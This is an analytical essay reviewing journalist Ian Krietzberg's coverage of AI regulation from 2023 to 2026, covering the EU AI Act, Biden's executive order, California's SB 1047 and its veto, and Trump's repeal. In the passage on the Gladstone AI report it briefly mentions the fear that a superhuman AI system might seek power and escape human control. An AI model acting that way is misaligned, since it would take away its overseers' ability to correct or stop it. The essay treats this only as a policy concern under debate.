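# Ian Krietzberg's reporting on AI regulation, 2023 to 2026

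## Who Krietzberg is and the first rules he covered, 2023 to mid-2024

Ian Krietzberg is an American journalist who writes about artificial intelligence. Since 2023 he has covered governments' attempts to regulate it, first for the financial news site TheStreet, then as editor-in-chief of The Deep View, a daily newsletter on AI, and since June 2025 for Puck, a subscription news company. In those years the European Union passed a comprehensive AI law, one US president issued an executive order on AI and the next rescinded it, and American states started passing their own AI laws while Congress argued over whether to let them. Broadly, Krietzberg wants binding rules and distrusts grand claims about AI, whether from people selling it or from people warning that it will end the world.

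Krietzberg began writing professionally in high school and edited his student newspaper until May 2022. He has written for CNBC and the local news network Patch, and at TheStreet he covered AI and Elon Musk's companies. At The Deep View, which he left in May 2025, he also hosted an interview podcast. Puck then hired him as its first AI correspondent. Roush described the job in *Puck hires Krietzberg to cover artificial intelligence* as mainly a twice-weekly newsletter. He now writes Puck's newsletter The Hidden Layer, and his current biography describes him as devoted to "sussing out what's real in a world of synthetic hype".

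How Krietzberg expresses his own views depends on the outlet. His TheStreet pieces are news reports, often centered on an interview, and most of the opinions in them belong to the people he quotes, though his choice of experts and occasional adjectives hint at his own. The Deep View ran short news items, and he ended some of the longer ones with a first-person passage headed "My thoughts". These passages are the best evidence of his own position. At Puck he writes for subscribers in a looser style that mixes reporting and judgment. When Congress dropped a plan to stop states from regulating AI, he reported that 99 senators had supported its removal and, in the same sentence, called the episode "a shocking twist".

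### The EU AI Act

Two measures that work very differently framed his early coverage. One was the EU AI Act, on which lawmakers reached a provisional deal in December 2023 and which entered into force in August 2024. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) traces the law's structure to Europe's product safety regime, under which a company has to meet safety requirements before it can sell a toy or a medical device. The EU applied the same thinking to AI systems and sorted them into tiers by how much harm their use could do, so the same image-recognition software might face almost no rules inside a video game and a great many in a police station.

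The Act bans the uses at the top, with some exceptions for law enforcement. The lawyer Abbey Block compared the provisional EU text with the American order in *Navigating the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2024). The banned systems Block listed exploit sensitive information or people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, for social scoring or for sorting people by biometric data. Social scoring means rating people on their behavior or personal traits and treating them better or worse as a result. For example, a city might deny housing to residents with low "trustworthiness" scores.

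The tier below the bans covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet certain duties. They must assess the risks and disclose information about the system before it reaches the EU market. Public bodies that use such a system must register it in an EU database, and the provisional text also required a "fundamental rights impact assessment" of how the system could affect the people it is used on. Block's example of a high-risk system is software meant to influence how people vote. Citizens can complain about these systems and ask for an explanation of decisions that affect their rights. Much of the law's practical effect comes from this tier, but its rules have been delayed. VOV World's *EU countries reach preliminary agreement on eased AI regulations* gives their new date as December 2027, more than a year later than planned.

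The lower tiers have much lighter requirements. The maker of an ordinary chatbot has to make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and a spam filter is almost entirely exempt.

General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because they have no single use to classify. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, can write a poem or screen job applicants. Lawmakers therefore gave these models separate duties. Nover's *EU lawmakers make AI history* reported that, under the December 2023 deal, all general-purpose models would face transparency rules and the riskier ones would face stricter safety measures. Nover put GPT-4 in the group that only had to disclose basic information.

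Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, complained that Europe would "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". Block worried that by the time the Act applied in full, in 2026 at the earliest, the technology might look nothing like what its drafters had in mind.

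### The Biden executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on October 30, 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It needs no vote in Congress, but it can only use powers that existing laws give the president, and the next president can cancel it. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens with AI's potential to make the world more prosperous and secure, then turns to the risks of fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security. Its instructions cover a similarly broad range of issues.

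Most of them told an agency to write guidelines or a report. The Commerce Department had to produce guidelines for developing AI safely and guidance on watermarking the government's own AI-generated content so that people could recognize it. The attorney general had to report on AI in the criminal justice system, including its use in sentencing, bail and police surveillance. Homeland Security had to speed up visas for foreigners coming to work on AI. Block saw a case for this approach, since a specialist agency may know its field better than a single regulator would. The danger was that several agencies could give the same company inconsistent instructions.

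One part of the order did bind companies directly. Digiday's *Biden's new executive order marks another inflection point for AI* noted that Biden invoked the Defense Production Act. That Korean War law lets a president make demands of private industry in the name of national defense. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that large AI developers and cloud providers had to share their safety tests with the government as a result. These were "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. Biden left the Commerce Department to decide which models counted, after consulting other agencies. Until it did, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

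As part of the same effort, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute two days after the signing. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes technical standards. The institute was set up to develop tests and guidance for advanced models, and it had no power to stop a company from releasing one.

Block's main complaint was about enforcement. The order largely did not specify what would happen to a company that failed to report, and some critics wondered whether it had any force. Opponents on the other side called it a "Red Tape Wishlist". Block could also easily imagine a later administration revoking the order, which happened in January 2025.

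### Reporting for TheStreet

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate committee in May 2023. In September, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted a forum with Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and others, hoping to lay the foundation for a bipartisan law. Fortune (2023) reported that civil rights groups and labor leaders also attended, and that Schumer invited all 100 senators but not the public. That same month, TheStreet and the Miami Herald ran an article headlined "The Laws to Regulate AI are Already in Place, Expert Argues". Perkins Coie's *Rebecca Engrav Quoted in the Miami Herald* (2023) records that the article quoted Engrav, one of the law firm's attorneys, on how existing law covers the industry.

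Krietzberg's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (March 2024) shows most clearly how he handled the subject. It covers a study of the risks of advanced AI that the State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people and produced nearly 300 pages. The article describes the study's two main concerns. People might use AI as a weapon, for cyberattacks, mass disinformation or eventually biological weapons, and a future system with superhuman abilities might seek power and escape human control. Gladstone called for interim safeguards, tighter control of the supply chain for advanced AI, money for safety research, a regulator that could license AI companies, and a corresponding international agency.

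Krietzberg wrote that the "glaring hole" in the reasoning was that Gladstone's case rested on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with roughly human-level abilities that many experts thought would never exist. He pointed out that Gladstone conceded there was no direct evidence that such a system would behave dangerously, or safely. He noted that one of the three authors had left the company on the day of publication to start a super PAC on AI safety. He also followed up on the odds of AI causing "global and irreversible effects", which Gladstone's technical sources had put at 4% to 20%. One of the authors later admitted on X that they had asked only "5-10" people.

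That last detail is the best thing in the article, because a range drawn from so few people, all picked by Gladstone, is almost useless for estimating the real odds. The AGI objection is weaker than Krietzberg made it sound. It applies to the fear of losing control, but much less to the fear of weapons, since nobody needs AGI to run a disinformation campaign or break into a network. A lack of evidence either way isn't reassuring either. Drug companies have to show that a product is safe before they sell it, and Gladstone wanted something similar for AI.

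His choice of sources also leaned toward skeptics. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, said "There's no science in X risk", meaning the risk of human extinction. Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, said that the same people alternate between selling utopia and selling doom, and that tech billionaires fund both. Both are serious researchers, but neither quotation was about Gladstone's study, and Venkatasubramanian's was from the previous year. Krietzberg also quoted two admirers of the study, the nonprofit Control AI and Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the nonprofit Fairly Trained.

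David Bader, the expert Krietzberg interviewed, was kinder to the plan than the rest of the article was. Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" and thought AGI was a long way off, but he liked the proposals, especially the one on securing the supply chain. He wanted more attention to algorithmic bias, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and he doubted that governments would manage to control AI even with new laws. When Krietzberg asked why the technology shouldn't simply be shut down, Bader replied that by that logic the country would have no cars or electricity. The headline's verdict, hype but "a good plan", is therefore Bader's, and Krietzberg's own judgment of the plan is hard to find in the piece.

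### Gladstone again, in The Deep View

In early June 2024, Gladstone published the first in a series of briefings for Congress drawn from the same study, and Krietzberg covered it in The Deep View's *Gladstone AI presents a policy guide for Congress*. Gladstone objected that companies train and release a model and often find out only afterwards what it can do. It called this "public experimentation" and said the order was backwards. It wanted developers of the most powerful systems to have to make a convincing case for safety before development. This is stricter than SB 1047, the California bill then before the legislature, which Krietzberg described as requiring safety tests before deployment. To make the requirement work, Gladstone proposed licenses, a dedicated regulator, penalties for companies that fell short and strong protection for whistleblowers.

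This account does not mention AGI. Krietzberg's example of a company discovering a product's flaws in public was Google's AI Overviews, the automatic summaries at the top of search results. He was much more sympathetic when AGI was not at issue. Under "My thoughts", he rejected the idea that regulation stifles innovation. He wrote that the right rules would "fuel the right kind of innovation", and that several researchers had told him regulation would create demand for responsible AI. He also pointed to social media, which governments had largely left alone for a long time, and wrote that this approach "hasn't worked".

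This argument is incomplete. Social media may well show that weak regulation does harm, but it doesn't show that strong regulation leaves innovation unharmed, which was the point Macron disputed. The unnamed researchers offer a prediction with no case to support it. The phrase "the right regulation" is also so vague that few people would disagree with it, and Krietzberg never said whether Gladstone's licenses qualified.

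He was also a little imprecise about the legal background. He called the EU AI Act "the only piece of legislation out there" and said it had "only just got implemented". But the Act had not yet entered into force, China had had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, and Colorado's governor had signed a state AI law a few weeks earlier. He was right that the United States had no federal law specific to AI and was not close to getting one. He partly blamed this on lobbying by the big technology companies.

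He had spent Wednesday of that week at an AI summit run by the news company Axios, where he thought the interviewers had asked "softballs" of people from Meta and Amazon's cloud business. He preferred Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told the audience not to let the technology intimidate them. She said ordinary people could ask how AI was affecting their lives, and how they wanted it to, without following the math. He also liked Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who argued that the AI boom owed less to scientific progress than to the data and computing power that a few giants had accumulated over two decades of tracking their users.

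Krietzberg told his readers that this was what "regulatory capture" meant, but the term usually describes an industry gaining so much influence over its regulator that the rules end up serving the industry. Whittaker was describing market power. Krietzberg did not discuss whether the licensing system Gladstone proposed, which he covered in the same issue, could lead to capture. Licensing can have that effect because Google can afford the lawyers and safety tests that a license would require, while a start-up may not be able to. Gladstone's proposal partly addressed this problem by aiming its rules at the developers of the most powerful systems, few of which are small companies.

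## California's SB 1047 and the argument over self-regulation, August to September 2024

Krietzberg had not said whether he supported Gladstone's licenses, but in August 2024 he defended a California bill, SB 1047, at length. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced it that February. The bill dealt with catastrophes, and Wiener's office gave the examples of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, and automated crime in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Because most of the leading AI companies are based in California and Congress had passed nothing similar, the bill would have set what Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, called "a de facto national standard".

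### What the bill required

The bill covered very few models. It applied to those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in the Biden executive order, at a cost of more than $100 million. By late August it also covered companies that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model, or training it further for their own purposes. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener told critics these limits would exempt most smaller start-ups. Krietzberg made the bill sound broader than it was by mistakenly treating the computing and cost tests as alternatives and later giving $10 million as the cost of training a model from scratch.

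The California Legislature's text required a developer, before training a model, to write a safety and security protocol and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant halting the model's training and every copy under the developer's control. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

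Other parts of the bill got less attention. An analysis for the California State Assembly, written before the August amendments, lists whistleblower protections and, from 2028, outside audits. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers and be able to cut them off. The state would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

The state attorney general would enforce these requirements in court. If a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed, the state could sue and have the model deleted.

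### The reply to Fei-Fei Li

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet dataset helped start the modern AI boom, opposed the bill in an op-ed in early August. Krietzberg responded on August 8 in *Ok Dr. Li, it's time to talk about California SB 1047*. He began by noting that Li's new start-up had reached a $1 billion valuation within months, partly on money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill. The investment was worth disclosing, but it has no bearing on whether Li was right.

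Li objected that the bill would make developers liable when other people misused their models. Krietzberg replied that developers were already liable under tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by someone else's carelessness. He wrote that SB 1047 was much narrower because the attorney general could sue only after a developer had skipped its safety duties and a catastrophe had occurred. He took this description from Wiener, and it was wrong at the time. Twelve days later, Krietzberg reported a new concession under which the attorney general could no longer sue before any harm had occurred.

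His argument was stronger on the "kill switch" that Li said would stifle open-source research. The bill didn't use that phrase, and its shutdown requirement didn't cover copies that a developer no longer controlled. But there was still reason to worry about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Once Meta has released such a model, it can't take it back or stop people from removing the safeguards. If a court might later ask whether Meta had been careful enough about what strangers would do with the model, the safest course would be to keep it private. Li thought this would badly hurt universities, which depend on models they could never afford to train. The immediate loss would have been small, since Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, was below the computing threshold. The risk was to later models.

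Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, objected more broadly that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared a general-purpose model to an electric motor, which can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. It would be odd to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb. The comparison is less convincing for a model that can help an amateur design the weapon, but it deserved an answer. Krietzberg mentioned Ng only as one of the bill's opponents.

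Li's last complaint was that the bill ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes. Krietzberg responded by pointing to AB 2655, a separate California bill on deceptive election deepfakes on large platforms, but he didn't address bias. People with no stake in a start-up shared Li's complaint. Alex Hanna, head of research at the Distributed AI Research institute, told KQED that California's lawmakers had focused too much on existential risk and not enough on discrimination. Hanna wanted them to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations instead. Timnit Gebru, whom Krietzberg had quoted in March arguing against talk of extinction, founded the institute. Still, one bill can't cover everything, and the complaint is a better argument for passing more laws than for rejecting SB 1047.

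Krietzberg's conclusion that "none of Dr. Li's arguments hold up" is too strong. He did accept as legitimate one criticism, from a group of students and professors at the University of California, that forecasts of AI risk lacked a scientific method. This mattered in practice because a developer would have had to judge in advance whether its model might cause a disaster. An academic quoted by Carnegie Mellon University complained that some clauses left AI developers with "no idea what to do".

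He also cited polls in which 77% of California voters supported the bill's proposals and 65% of Californians supported the bill itself. The second figure came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the supporters' side, covers a dispute over how pollsters worded their questions. The wording matters a lot because few voters are likely to have read the bill.

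### The amendments and the lobbying

Wiener amended the bill substantially on August 15, mostly along lines that Anthropic had proposed. Krietzberg listed the changes on August 20 in *California's controversial SB 1047 gets watered down*. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, a planned state agency for the largest models, and gave some of its work to existing agencies. People who lied about their safety tests would face only civil penalties. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent disaster instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases, means doing what a careful developer would have done, so a developer could meet it even if it turned out to be wrong about its model.

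The attorney general also lost most of the power to sue before harm occurred. Krietzberg wrote that all of it was gone, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), developers could still be liable for an "imminent threat to public safety". Krietzberg also quoted Bruna de Castro e Silva, a governance specialist at Saidot, who said that the revised bill addressed safety "only after damage has occurred". This overstates the change too, because developers still had to write a protocol and test their models beforehand, even if the state had fewer ways to punish them for doing it badly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in KQED's *California Blinks*, considered what was left mainly symbolic.

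The concessions did not end the opposition. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, came out against the bill and recommended Li's arguments. Mozilla and the AI company Hugging Face wanted better protection for open source. Google, Meta and trade groups representing the biggest technology companies lobbied against the bill.

Eight members of Congress had asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047 if it passed. Krietzberg found that five of them had received money from the political action committee of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group. Google was the top contributor to Zoe Lofgren, one of the five. Andreessen Horowitz had so far made nearly $52 million in political contributions in 2024 and spent $940,000 on lobbying.

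This evidence is weaker than it looks. Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley and would hear from Google with or without a donation. The lobbying figure comes from federal filings, so it excludes lobbying in Sacramento, where legislators were deciding on the bill. Much of Andreessen Horowitz's $52 million went to a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. The lobbying in California is stronger evidence. Fortune found that OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator all had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047. An angry opinion piece, Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, added that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of the governor.

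OpenAI's position bothered Krietzberg most. In his Senate testimony of May 2023, Altman had proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models, along with safety standards and independent audits. His company now opposed a bill that included audits but no licenses. Krietzberg wrote that Altman's plea for regulation "now sounds extraordinarily thin".

OpenAI defended its opposition by arguing that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, an objection that the law firm Linklaters quoted in its account of the veto. It also argued that the federal government should handle national security risks because it has the relevant expertise and can set one rule for the whole country. This is consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he asked Congress rather than the states to act.

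But Congress was not about to act. Wiener said he would support a federal law and that California had to lead until there was one. A company gives up very little by accepting only federal regulation when Congress isn't regulating. The complaint about innovation is also hard to reconcile with the testimony, because a federal license would probably slow a developer more than SB 1047 would. OpenAI may have disliked this particular bill, or changed its mind since 2023. A guest on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* gave a less generous explanation, that telling people your product is terrifying makes "a counterintuitively very good sales pitch" and helps with recruiting.

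### "Regardless of the hype"

Krietzberg returned to the bill around August 26, in *OpenAI whistleblowers like SB 1047*, after two public letters had appeared. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and that it could manage the "compliance burden", but it was still concerned that the bill allowed some enforcement before harm occurred. Wiener said he had accepted "some, but not all" of Anthropic's requests. He replied "that's called democracy" when someone asked whether the company's role in shaping the bill was a conflict of interest.

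The other letter came from William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, two former OpenAI employees. They had joined the company to make its systems safe and resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop them safely and honestly. They were "disappointed but not surprised" that OpenAI was lobbying against the bill, and accused it of fearmongering. They preferred Anthropic's approach, although they disagreed with some of the changes it had requested.

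Anthropic's letter is good evidence against the predictions of ruin, because the company would have had to meet the same requirements as OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that the bill was good, because Anthropic had helped to soften it, and a company that already spends heavily on safety testing loses less than its rivals when testing becomes compulsory. The letter is also hard to reconcile with Krietzberg's remark, in the same item, that Big Tech seemed to "balk at any piece of legislation anyone can come up with". On August 8 he had counted Anthropic among the companies balking. Axios (2024) noted that Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, also backed the bill.

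Krietzberg ends the item with a short argument for regulation. AI companies say their products could cause a catastrophe. He points out that airlines, drug makers, construction firms, fishing fleets and oil producers all answer to regulators, so it would not be strange for AI companies to do the same. He also argues, following Marcus, that voluntary commitments are not enough. He concludes that governments should regulate the companies for the risk they describe, "regardless of the hype inherent to such statements".

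This allowed him to defend a bill about catastrophes while keeping his doubts about AGI, because he could hold OpenAI to its warnings without believing them. He had been blunter on August 8, when he brought up a 2023 statement calling for action on the "extinction risk" from AI, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed. Krietzberg asked whether SB 1047 wouldn't do exactly what they had called for, and concluded that "these people don't believe their own hype".

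The charge of inconsistency against OpenAI is fair, but it doesn't show that the risk is real. If the warnings were mostly marketing, as Krietzberg suspected, then California would have been legislating against something unlikely, and embarrassing the marketers is a poor reason to pass a law. The charge also gives no reason to prefer SB 1047 to any other law. The extinction statement was one sentence long and proposed no policy, so people could sign it sincerely and still think Wiener's bill was a mistake. Nor does the charge apply to many of the bill's loudest opponents. Li and Ng hadn't signed the statement, and Andreessen Horowitz had openly scoffed at such fears.

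The comparison with other industries is also imperfect because in 2024 there was no test for whether an AI model could help cause a catastrophe that was comparable to the tests for aircraft and medicines. Regulators in those industries know a good deal about how planes crash and how drugs harm people, and they have well-tested ways to check for both.

Krietzberg came close to a better argument when he wrote that the bill told companies to "put your money where your mouth is". If the models were harmless, the companies would never face a lawsuit over a disaster, and the remaining burden would mostly be safety work that the largest developers had already promised to do. Wiener made this argument himself, presenting the bill as a way of writing existing voluntary commitments into law. The argument holds even if a disaster is unlikely, as long as one is possible and would be very bad, and the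 bill adds little burden.

Supporters and opponents disagreed about how burdensome SB 1047 was. In *In Support of SB 1047*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it mild. He could think of only one good reason for so many technology leaders to fight it: they saw it as a stalking horse for stricter laws later. The policy writer Dean Ball called the bill sweeping in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* He pointed out that the public debate had been almost entirely about liability and had largely passed over the customer checks at data centers, the new auditing industry with its own regulator, and the public computing cluster. Krietzberg's August 8 summary of "the reality of SB 1047" left out all three.

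Krietzberg wrote that regulation made "the most sense at the federal level", because state laws produce a patchwork that makes compliance difficult. He agreed with OpenAI about that, but accepted a state law because Congress was moving so slowly. He didn't say how to avoid a patchwork if enough other states passed their own laws for the same reason.

Krietzberg's fullest case against self-regulation came on October 2, in *The strange story of OpenAI and Sam Altman*. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. It later took about $13 billion from Microsoft, but its nonprofit board stayed in charge, and Altman said it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him in November 2023, but he was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left. Helen Toner, one of those directors, concluded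 that companies under this kind of financial pressure can't regulate themselves. By the fall of 2024, OpenAI reportedly planned to end the nonprofit's control. Krietzberg wrote that the public could not trust such companies to put people before profit, and that the law had to change their incentives.

This is much more persuasive than the argument about hype, because it rests on what happened when a company's own safeguard was seriously tested. But it covers only one company, and it doesn't show which law would work better. Krietzberg also wrote off the nonprofit too early. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would remain in control. That rather helps his case, since it took outside officials to bring about the change.

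### The veto

The state Senate had approved an early version of the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to Bustamante's summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The final vote, at the end of August, was 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

In his veto message, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced on thezvi, Newsom warned that a law aimed only at the biggest models could give the public a false sense of security. His reason was that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" (MPR News, 2024). He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or operating in a high-risk setting. That objection is close to the thinking behind the EU AI Act.

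The point about small models is serious, because a modest model trained on biological data could be more useful to someone making a weapon than a huge chatbot. But the Biden executive order had already addressed this with a lower threshold for biological models, and California could have done the same. Newsom's reasoning also supports regulating more companies, including the start-ups that opponents of the bill said they were protecting. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied that it mostly just required developers to have, publish and follow a safety policy.

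Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence and science (quoted in Longterm Wiki), whereas OpenAI had argued that the matter should be left to the federal government. He asked a group of experts, including Li, to help work out what that approach should be. Wiener responded that the veto left the most powerful developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Michigan Public, 2024).

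Krietzberg gave the veto little space the next day. His lead item, *California Gov. signs AI transparency bill*, was about AB 2013, which Newsom had signed the same weekend. That law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted work. Krietzberg expected it to help artists and writers sue. He wrote that SB 1047 "was flawed", without naming the flaws, and that targeted laws like AB 2013 were generally better, but he regretted that Silicon Valley's "twisted incentives" would continue unchecked.

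It was a noticeable retreat from August, when he had mostly pointed out flaws in other people's objections. His preference for targeted laws is also an early sign of his doubts in 2025 about regulating "AI" as if it were one thing. But AB 2013 could not have replaced SB 1047, because disclosing what a model was trained on does not stop anyone from using it to attack a power grid.

Krietzberg returned to the veto on November 5 with an interview, *AIPI director on what comes after SB 1047 veto*. Daniel Colson, the think tank's director, said that the industry had fought in bad faith and that the fight had been "dirty". He also said that the heads of the AI labs wanted clear rules that applied to everyone, while the venture capitalists, who were behind much of the opposition, wanted no rules at all. Krietzberg's August pieces had mostly missed this distinction, which fits Anthropic and Andreessen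 Horowitz well but OpenAI less well.

Colson thought it "beyond likely" that SB 1047 would return in the next session. Krietzberg had been more pessimistic in August, predicting that the United States probably wouldn't regulate AI, just as it hadn't regulated social media. The bill returned as SB 53, which the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called a "weaker sequel". Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

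## The repeal of Biden's order and the EU Act's first bans, January to May 2025

In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to the White House, The Deep View ran a five-part series on the year ahead. Krietzberg devoted the last part, *Progress & Predictions 2025*, to oversight and regulation. Most of it reported what other people expected, but he ended with his own forecasts.

Krietzberg expected Trump to repeal the Biden executive order "almost immediately", and wrote that he would be surprised if nothing replaced it. Overall, he expected a "blind push for 'innovation'" and a retreat from regulation, especially of AI's effects on the environment. Congress had shown interest in AI rules since 2023, but he would be "very surprised" if anything came of it. He expected the states, led by California, to set the standard for AI companies instead. He thought that standard would solidify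 in 2025, "though it won't be especially high".

The first forecast, that the order would be repealed, was safe because the Republican Party had already called for it. Fortune reported in July 2024 that the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz had read the party's promise aloud on a podcast and said it sounded like a good plan. Everyone Krietzberg interviewed also expected repeal. The forecast of a replacement was less obvious. Trump had issued an AI order in his first term, which Krietzberg argued became the foundation for Biden's. The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* gives the same history.

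Krietzberg was less sure what the industry would do. He thought the patchwork of state rules might push companies to lobby for a small amount of federal regulation, which would give them one set of guidelines. He stressed that this was "a big 'might'".

This reasoning is incomplete because a light federal law would get rid of the patchwork only if it also overrode the state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Otherwise companies would have one more set of rules to follow. A company in this position really wants preemption, and it might be happy to get that without any federal rules.

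Yash Sheth, a co-founder of the AI company Galileo, gave Krietzberg a different reason to expect lobbying. He said investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and companies could earn that money back only if the right regulations let them deploy the technology freely.

Daniel Colson, the think tank director whom Krietzberg had interviewed after the SB 1047 veto, again expected a version of the bill to return and thought it might become law this time. He predicted a wave of state laws of uneven quality, and bipartisan support in Washington for export controls and security requirements. He also imagined a deal between safety advocates and moderate deregulators, with more oversight in critical areas and fewer barriers elsewhere. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI expected deregulation but thought that much of Biden's order would survive in some form. Liran Hason, whose company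 Aporia sells guardrails for AI systems, also expected lighter regulation and argued for "strong, enforceable guardrails".

### The repeal

Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on January 20, his first day in office, and signed his own three days later. Krietzberg covered both on January 27 in *Biden called for 'safe, secure' AI*. He found the new order short on specifics. It gave a small group of advisers, including venture capitalist David Sacks, 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. It required agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and suspend anything that conflicted with the goal of American dominance in AI.

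Krietzberg was right that a replacement would follow, and it came within days. But his reason for expecting one had suggested more continuity than there was. He himself noted that Trump's 2020 order had called for transparency, accountability and safety, and that the new one dropped all three. Trump also didn't replace the requirement to share safety tests, the one part of Biden's order that had bound companies directly. Eric Gastfriend, who runs the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the new order a "placeholder" and said agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's policies.

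Krietzberg tried to find out what would happen to that work. Biden had required every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer. Krietzberg asked five agencies and the US AI Safety Institute about their AI operations, and none replied. He did have figures from a Stanford paper showing that, by October 2024, about 80 of 266 agencies had publicly named an AI officer, including all 24 major ones, and that 89% of the officers already had another executive job. These numbers make the Biden order look less formidable than its supporters or opponents suggested, since a year after the signing most agencies had not publicly completed one of its simplest tasks.

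Hansen's guess was partly right. In April 2025 the White House told agencies to keep their chief AI officers, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a narrower mission.

Colson told Krietzberg that Trump's order contained "excellent foundational pillars", which was surprising praise from the head of a think tank that favors regulation. Krietzberg did not ask him to explain it, but then reminded readers that the think tank's own polls showed majority support for safety rules.

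Krietzberg expected the Action Plan to contain no civil rights protections or transparency requirements. The plan, released in July, said Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", a line that Bracewell's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* quotes. Fortune (2025) described Sacks and two other White House officials as advocates of rapid deployment and minimal regulation. Krietzberg was right about the direction, but he hadn't predicted that the plan would also back government testing of frontier models for national security risks.

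### The EU AI Act's first bans and its changing timetable

The first obligations of the EU AI Act took effect on February 2, 2025. Krietzberg reported on them two days later in *EU wades into open source as AI Act enters into force*. Companies could no longer use AI for social scoring, for certain kinds of manipulation, or to read people's emotions in workplaces and schools. They also had to make sure their staff understood the AI systems they worked with.

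He made two mistakes about these rules. He wrote that companies could "now face fines", but the Act's penalties didn't apply until August. He also wrote that the bans did not cover law enforcement. Police have exceptions, but one ban restricts their use of live facial recognition in public places, and another forbids them from predicting that someone will commit a crime based only on that person's profile or personality.

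Krietzberg was more interested in a separate announcement that twenty European research institutions and companies planned to build OpenEuroLLM, a family of open-source language models that would comply with the Act. The budget was about $38 million, reportedly excluding computing power. He admitted that this was tiny by American standards but thought the project could build on existing open models. If it worked, Europe would depend less on companies like Meta, which had delayed or withheld AI products there, and those companies would lose their bargaining power.

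This is a sensible point about regulation as well as industry, because a government can more easily enforce rules against a company whose products it can do without. But a European model would have to be good enough for people to choose it over Meta's, and Krietzberg didn't explain how the project would do that with $38 million.

His dates for the Act have proved wrong. In January he had written that it would be "fully in force by 2026", and in February he again gave August 2026 as the end of the process. That was already slightly wrong, because the original schedule ended on August 2, 2027, according to Osborne (2025) in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. The last rules on that schedule were for AI built into products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. August 2026 was still the most important date, since that was when the rules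 for high-risk systems were due to apply, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025).

In May 2026, The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) reported that EU negotiators had agreed on amendments that would delay the main high-risk rules until December 2027. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national governments, still had to formally adopt them.

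The rules for general-purpose models took effect sooner, on August 2, 2025, as the timeline in the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA* shows. The 2026 amendments gave the EU's AI Office stronger powers to enforce them. The office planned to keep relying mainly on technical talks with companies and to use its formal powers where talks failed, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter.

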